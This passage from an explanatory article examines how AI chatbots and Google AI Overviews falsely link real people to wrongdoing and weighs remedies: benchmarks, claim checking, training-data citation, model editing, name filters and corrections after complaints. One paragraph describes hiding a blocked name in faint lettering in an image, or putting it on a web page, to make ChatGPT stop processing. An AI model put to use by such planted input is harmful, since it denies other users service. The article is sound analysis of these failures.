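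Newer models sometimes guess more often than older ones. The rate rose from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, and from Gemini 4 Argon to the later, more accurate Carbon.

Results from different years are harder to compare. GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81% in 2025, but Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy and revised ambiguous ones. Most models have lower net scores on the new version for that reason, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. A model can also easily get a low hallucination rate by refusing every question. Jackson and colleagues point out that such a model would have ranked fourth on net score among the 36 they tested, because only three scored above zero.

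The test's questions have short, exact answers that mostly only an expert would know, so the 59% is not the chance that GPT-6.2 Astra will name the wrong culprit in a scandal.

Artificial Analysis describes the rate as a tendency to guess, but a model can also give a wrong answer to which it assigns a very high probability. The net score subtracts one point for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score whenever the model is more than 50% sure. Suppose a model is 97% sure that Deloitte audited Patisserie Valerie. Declining would give a better expected score only if the penalty for a wrong answer were more than 0.97/0.03, or about 32 points. With a penalty that large, the model should also decline every question it would have answered correctly with less than 97% confidence.

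In Cheang and colleagues' experiment, refusal training hardly affected associated errors, so abstention should miss much the same false pairings as a probe. It may prevent peer swaps about small, unfamiliar firms, but it should be much less effective against role swaps like the one in Brian Hood's case.

### Looking the answer up

Retrieval can help with confident errors because it gives the model text that contradicts them. The best evidence comes from Hu and colleagues, who asked models questions about similar scientists. The models made few or no errors once they had both scientists' profiles, though web pages are rarely as tidy as those profiles.

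*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) tested how well Google's answers match the pages they cite. Its software split 7,491 AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and gave each claim one of five labels.

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page literally supports the claim |
| Vague | A reader could infer the claim from a cited page |
| Ambiguous | Two cited pages conflict |
| Incorrect | A cited page directly contradicts the claim |
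| Omitted | No cited page deals with the substance of the claim |

The software labelled 84.6% of the claims "clear". The study's accuracy figures imply that roughly 12% were ambiguous, incorrect or omitted. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of medical Overviews, cites research on non-medical queries, where the citations did not support 11% of claims.

The AI start-up Oumi found about nine Overviews in ten accurate, but about half contained facts that the cited sources did not support. This sounds much worse than the larger study's result, partly because Oumi counted Overviews rather than individual claims. The Overviews in the larger study contained 13 claims each on average. If every claim had an independent 12% chance of lacking proper support, about four Overviews in five would contain at least one such claim. Unsupported claims probably cluster in the same answers, which would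 lower that share, so a figure of one half is not surprising.

According to The Decoder, Overviews were more accurate when they ran on Google's Gemini 3 model than on Gemini 2, but the share of correct answers that their links did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. The model may have taken the unsupported facts from its weights, or from pages that Google fetched but did not display. As in the Grimmer case, a reader can't tell which.

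TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews* reports Google's objection that the OpenAI benchmark Oumi used contains mistakes. Any such mistakes would affect the accuracy figure more than the comparison between the answers and their links.

A citation may also lead to an unhelpful page. When an Overview gave an opening date for the Bob Marley Museum, one of its links went to a travel blog with inexact information. Another went to a Wikipedia page that gave the founding year as both 1986 and 1987, the Miami Herald reports.

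### Checking the actor and the role

A cited page can support almost everything in a false pairing of actor and event, because the event really happened. A useful check therefore has to test whether the page links the two. For each statement that someone did something, the check would consist of three questions about the cited passage.

1. Does the passage describe this event?
2. Does it name this actor, and do details such as age, job and town fit the same person?
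3. Does it give the actor the role that the answer gives?

If any answer is no, the software should remove the name or find a better source.

In the Grimmer case, the eight cited pages would have passed the first question, because they confirmed the disappearance and the confession, but failed the second, because none of them named the newspaper designer. If Google's software had also fetched the *Herald*'s own page, it would have passed both, since the designer's name appeared beside a story about the case. Only the third question would then have caught the error, because the name was in a credit line for an illustration.

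The table shows the check applied to this case and three others, including the hypothetical examples of the dentist and accounting firm A.

| Statement and source | Event | Actor | Role | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The designer confessed (eight cited pages) | Yes | No | No | Caught |
| The designer confessed (the *Herald*'s page) | Yes | Yes | No | Caught by the role alone |
| The Munich publishers were linked to a scam (first cited article) | Yes | No | No | Caught |
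| A dentist took bribes (article about a mayor of the same name) | Yes | Name only | Yes | Missed if the check compares only names |
| Firm A was fined (a page that wrongly blames A) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Missed |

The last error would get through any check against that page. Only a second, independent source could expose it.

Published tests of claim-by-claim checking show encouraging results for the comparison itself. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, two people re-labelled 100 of the software's verdicts, and the final human label agreed with the software on 98. The sample apparently had only 20 verdicts for each label, and one of the 20 "clear" verdicts was wrong, which is compatible with a true accuracy for that label of between about 75% and nearly 100%. The test also gives no separate figure for claims about who did what.

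Splitting an answer into claims caused more trouble than judging them. In a sample of 1,379 extracted claims, only 24 were wrong, but the software missed 273 other facts in the same answers, about one in six. An accusation missed this way is never checked. Splitting can also separate a claim from the person it is about. "He was sentenced to 21 years" can't be checked on its own unless the software replaces "he" with a name and enough detail to identify the man.

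The usual check, which looks up each fact separately, fails when people share a name. After finding the merged biography of Dick Hanley, Chiang and Lee tested the standard version, FActScore, against their own D-FActScore, which counts a fact as correct only if it is true of the same person as the facts around it. They used biographies that models had written from retrieved passages, and the four open models they tested scored more than 10% lower on D-FActScore. The merged biographies also scored too high on citation recall, a common measure of whether the cited passages support each sentence.

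A checker that compares identities needs more than a name, but a short news report may give only a name and a crime. If the page doesn't show whether the convicted Ashley MacIsaac is the fiddler, the statement should fail the check and be removed. This would sometimes remove a true statement, which seems reasonable when the statement is that a man is a sex offender.

### Citing the training data

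When a language model answers from what it learned in training, without retrieving a page, the reader has no source to check. In their 2024 paper on source-aware training, Khalifa and colleagues tried to make a model cite the training documents that supported its answers. They attached an identifier to each document so that the model learned to associate the document's facts with that identifier. They then fine-tuned the model on examples of answering a question and citing the right identifier. With a small model and invented biographies, this taught the model to cite documents it had learned from and only slightly reduced its ability to predict text. The method worked well only when the training data also included altered versions of the documents.

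In *Cite Pretrain* (2025), Huang and colleagues used larger models and real text, including Wikipedia and scientific papers. They restated each fact in several ways and trained the model to go from source to fact and from fact to source. Citation precision was up to 30% higher than when they only attached identifiers.

Neither method prevents a false pairing directly. A model could cite an accurate report on the banknote scandal and still say that Hood took part in the bribery. A reader could then open the cited report and find the mistake, which an ordinary answer from the model's weights doesn't allow. But if the model had guessed, it might cite a document unrelated to the guess. Developers would also have to add the identifiers during training, so the method can't recover sources for a model already trained without them.

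OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, needs no special training. Jiacheng Liu and colleagues designed it to search the training data of the institute's OLMo models, which is public and runs to trillions of tokens. In a few seconds, it finds stretches of an answer that appear word for word in that data, keeps the longest and most distinctive ones, and displays the documents that contain them.

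If OLMo wrote that the regulator had fined firm A over the collapse, the tool might highlight "over its audit of the collapsed company" and show a report about firm B. A careful reader would notice the wrong name. But the tool might equally highlight a stock phrase from an unrelated story. Finding no match for the whole sentence would be weak evidence that it was false, because a true sentence in new words would have no match either. Liu and colleagues also warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the model to write the passage.

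Other methods estimate which documents influenced an answer. Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, did this for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on more than 160 billion tokens. Their method was best at finding documents that affected the model's predictions, but an ordinary keyword search was better at finding documents that stated the fact in the answer. Some of the influential documents never stated it, and only reinforced the model's tendency to predict common names or the kind of answer that fits.

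A false pairing may come from training documents that are themselves accurate. Perhaps no document says that Deloitte audited Patisserie Valerie, and the error comes from thousands of reports that describe Deloitte as an auditor. In that case, a developer who traced the answer to its sources would find nothing false to delete. Tools for tracing answers also need the training data, which the companies behind the best-known chatbots don't publish.

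### Editing one association

A developer who knows that a model makes a particular false statement can try to change the weights that produce it. Meng and colleagues' method edits one feed-forward block to change its output for the hidden state at the end of a subject's name. To correct the statement about Hood, the edit would make the state at the end of "Brian Hood" produce "whistleblower" instead of "culprit".

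That mechanism explains why the correction may not carry over to other questions. Someone who asks "Who took the bribes in the banknote scandal?" hasn't typed Hood's name, so the state that triggers the edit never occurs before the model answers, and his name may still appear in the answer. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that changing a model's answer about the Space Needle's location does not change its answer to a request for a famous landmark in Seattle, and that correcting both takes two edits.

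An edit can also change one fact without changing others that follow from it. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen et al., 2023) tested this with about 5,000 edits. If an edit gives a man a new brother, for instance, the model should also change its answer about who his parents' children are. The editing methods tested often failed to make such changes. Putting the new fact in the model's context worked better than any of them.

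Edits can also damage a model's other answers. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues (2023) placed the edited statement in front of questions about other subjects and found that the edit affected answers it should not have changed, a side effect the standard tests had missed. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024), Yang and colleagues found that a single edit could sometimes ruin a model's performance on a wide range of tasks. The models tested were mostly small open ones, and newer methods do less harm, but a company would still have to test every edit it made for every person who complained.

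Cohen and colleagues' result suggests an easier remedy. Whenever a user types Hood's name, the chatbot's software could add a verified note to the context saying that he reported the bribery. This doesn't change the model's weights and is easy to undo. Like the edit, though, it won't help when a question doesn't mention Hood. For a common name, the software would also have to identify which person the user meant.

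### Blocking a name

In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT would not write the name "David Mayer". Its answer broke off at the name and an error message appeared. Benj Edwards reported in *Ars Technica* that other names had the same effect, among them Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of sexual harassment. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and unblocked the name.

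An answer that stops mid-sentence suggests a filter on the model's output rather than a change to the model. Such a filter is reliable in the narrow sense that the accusation can't appear beside the blocked name, whatever the user asks and whatever the weights contain.

Filtering out a name also blocks every true statement about the person. ChatGPT could no longer say that Hood had exposed the bribery. It also couldn't write about anyone else called Jonathan Turley, because a filter that matches letters can't distinguish between people with the same name. noyb described the same problem in an earlier complaint, from April 2024, about a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block the date only by blocking all information about the person.

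People could also use the filter to disrupt ChatGPT for other users. Edwards described how the prompt engineer Riley Goodside put the name "David Mayer" in faint lettering in an image, which made ChatGPT stop when it processed the image. Anyone could have put a blocked name on a web page to prevent ChatGPT from summarising the page.

The filter misses accusations that identify a person without naming them. ChatGPT could still have said that the mayor of Hepburn Shire took bribes, and local readers would have known that this was Hood. A filter could instead look for a name combined with an accusation, which would let true statements through. But "took bribes", "was implicated" and "accepted payments" all make much the same charge, so the software would have to classify phrases by meaning rather than match words, and would sometimes make mistakes.

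### Removing an answer after a complaint

Companies usually act after someone complains, and what they change determines how much the correction covers.

| What the company changes | What can bring the error back |
|---|---|
| The stored text of one answer | The same search, if the system writes a new answer |
| The answer to one search query | The same question in other words |
| The list of pages the software may retrieve | Another page with the same names, or the weights |
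| The association in the weights | A question that starts from the event, or a misread page |
| Every output that contains the name | A description that does not use the name |

The German cases, in which similar statements appeared again after a complaint, fit the first two rows best. An order that forbids specific sentences would always be incomplete, because the system can word the same accusation in more ways than anyone could list. An order against the claim itself covers more, but Google then has to recognise the claim in every new wording, which again requires checking who did what.

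It is also hard to tell whether a correction has worked. The Miami Herald notes that the same search can bring up an accurate answer and, seconds later, an inaccurate one. If an error appears in one search in a hundred, a person who repeats the search ten times has a 90% chance of never seeing it. It would take about 300 searches without an error to be 95% sure that the error rate was below 1%, and that would cover only one wording of the question.

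Someone who has been falsely accused is unlikely to run 300 searches, and would have to repeat them each time Google updated its model or a new page appeared. Google could automate this by saving the original query, generating several hundred rewordings, including some that mention only the event, and running them after each update.
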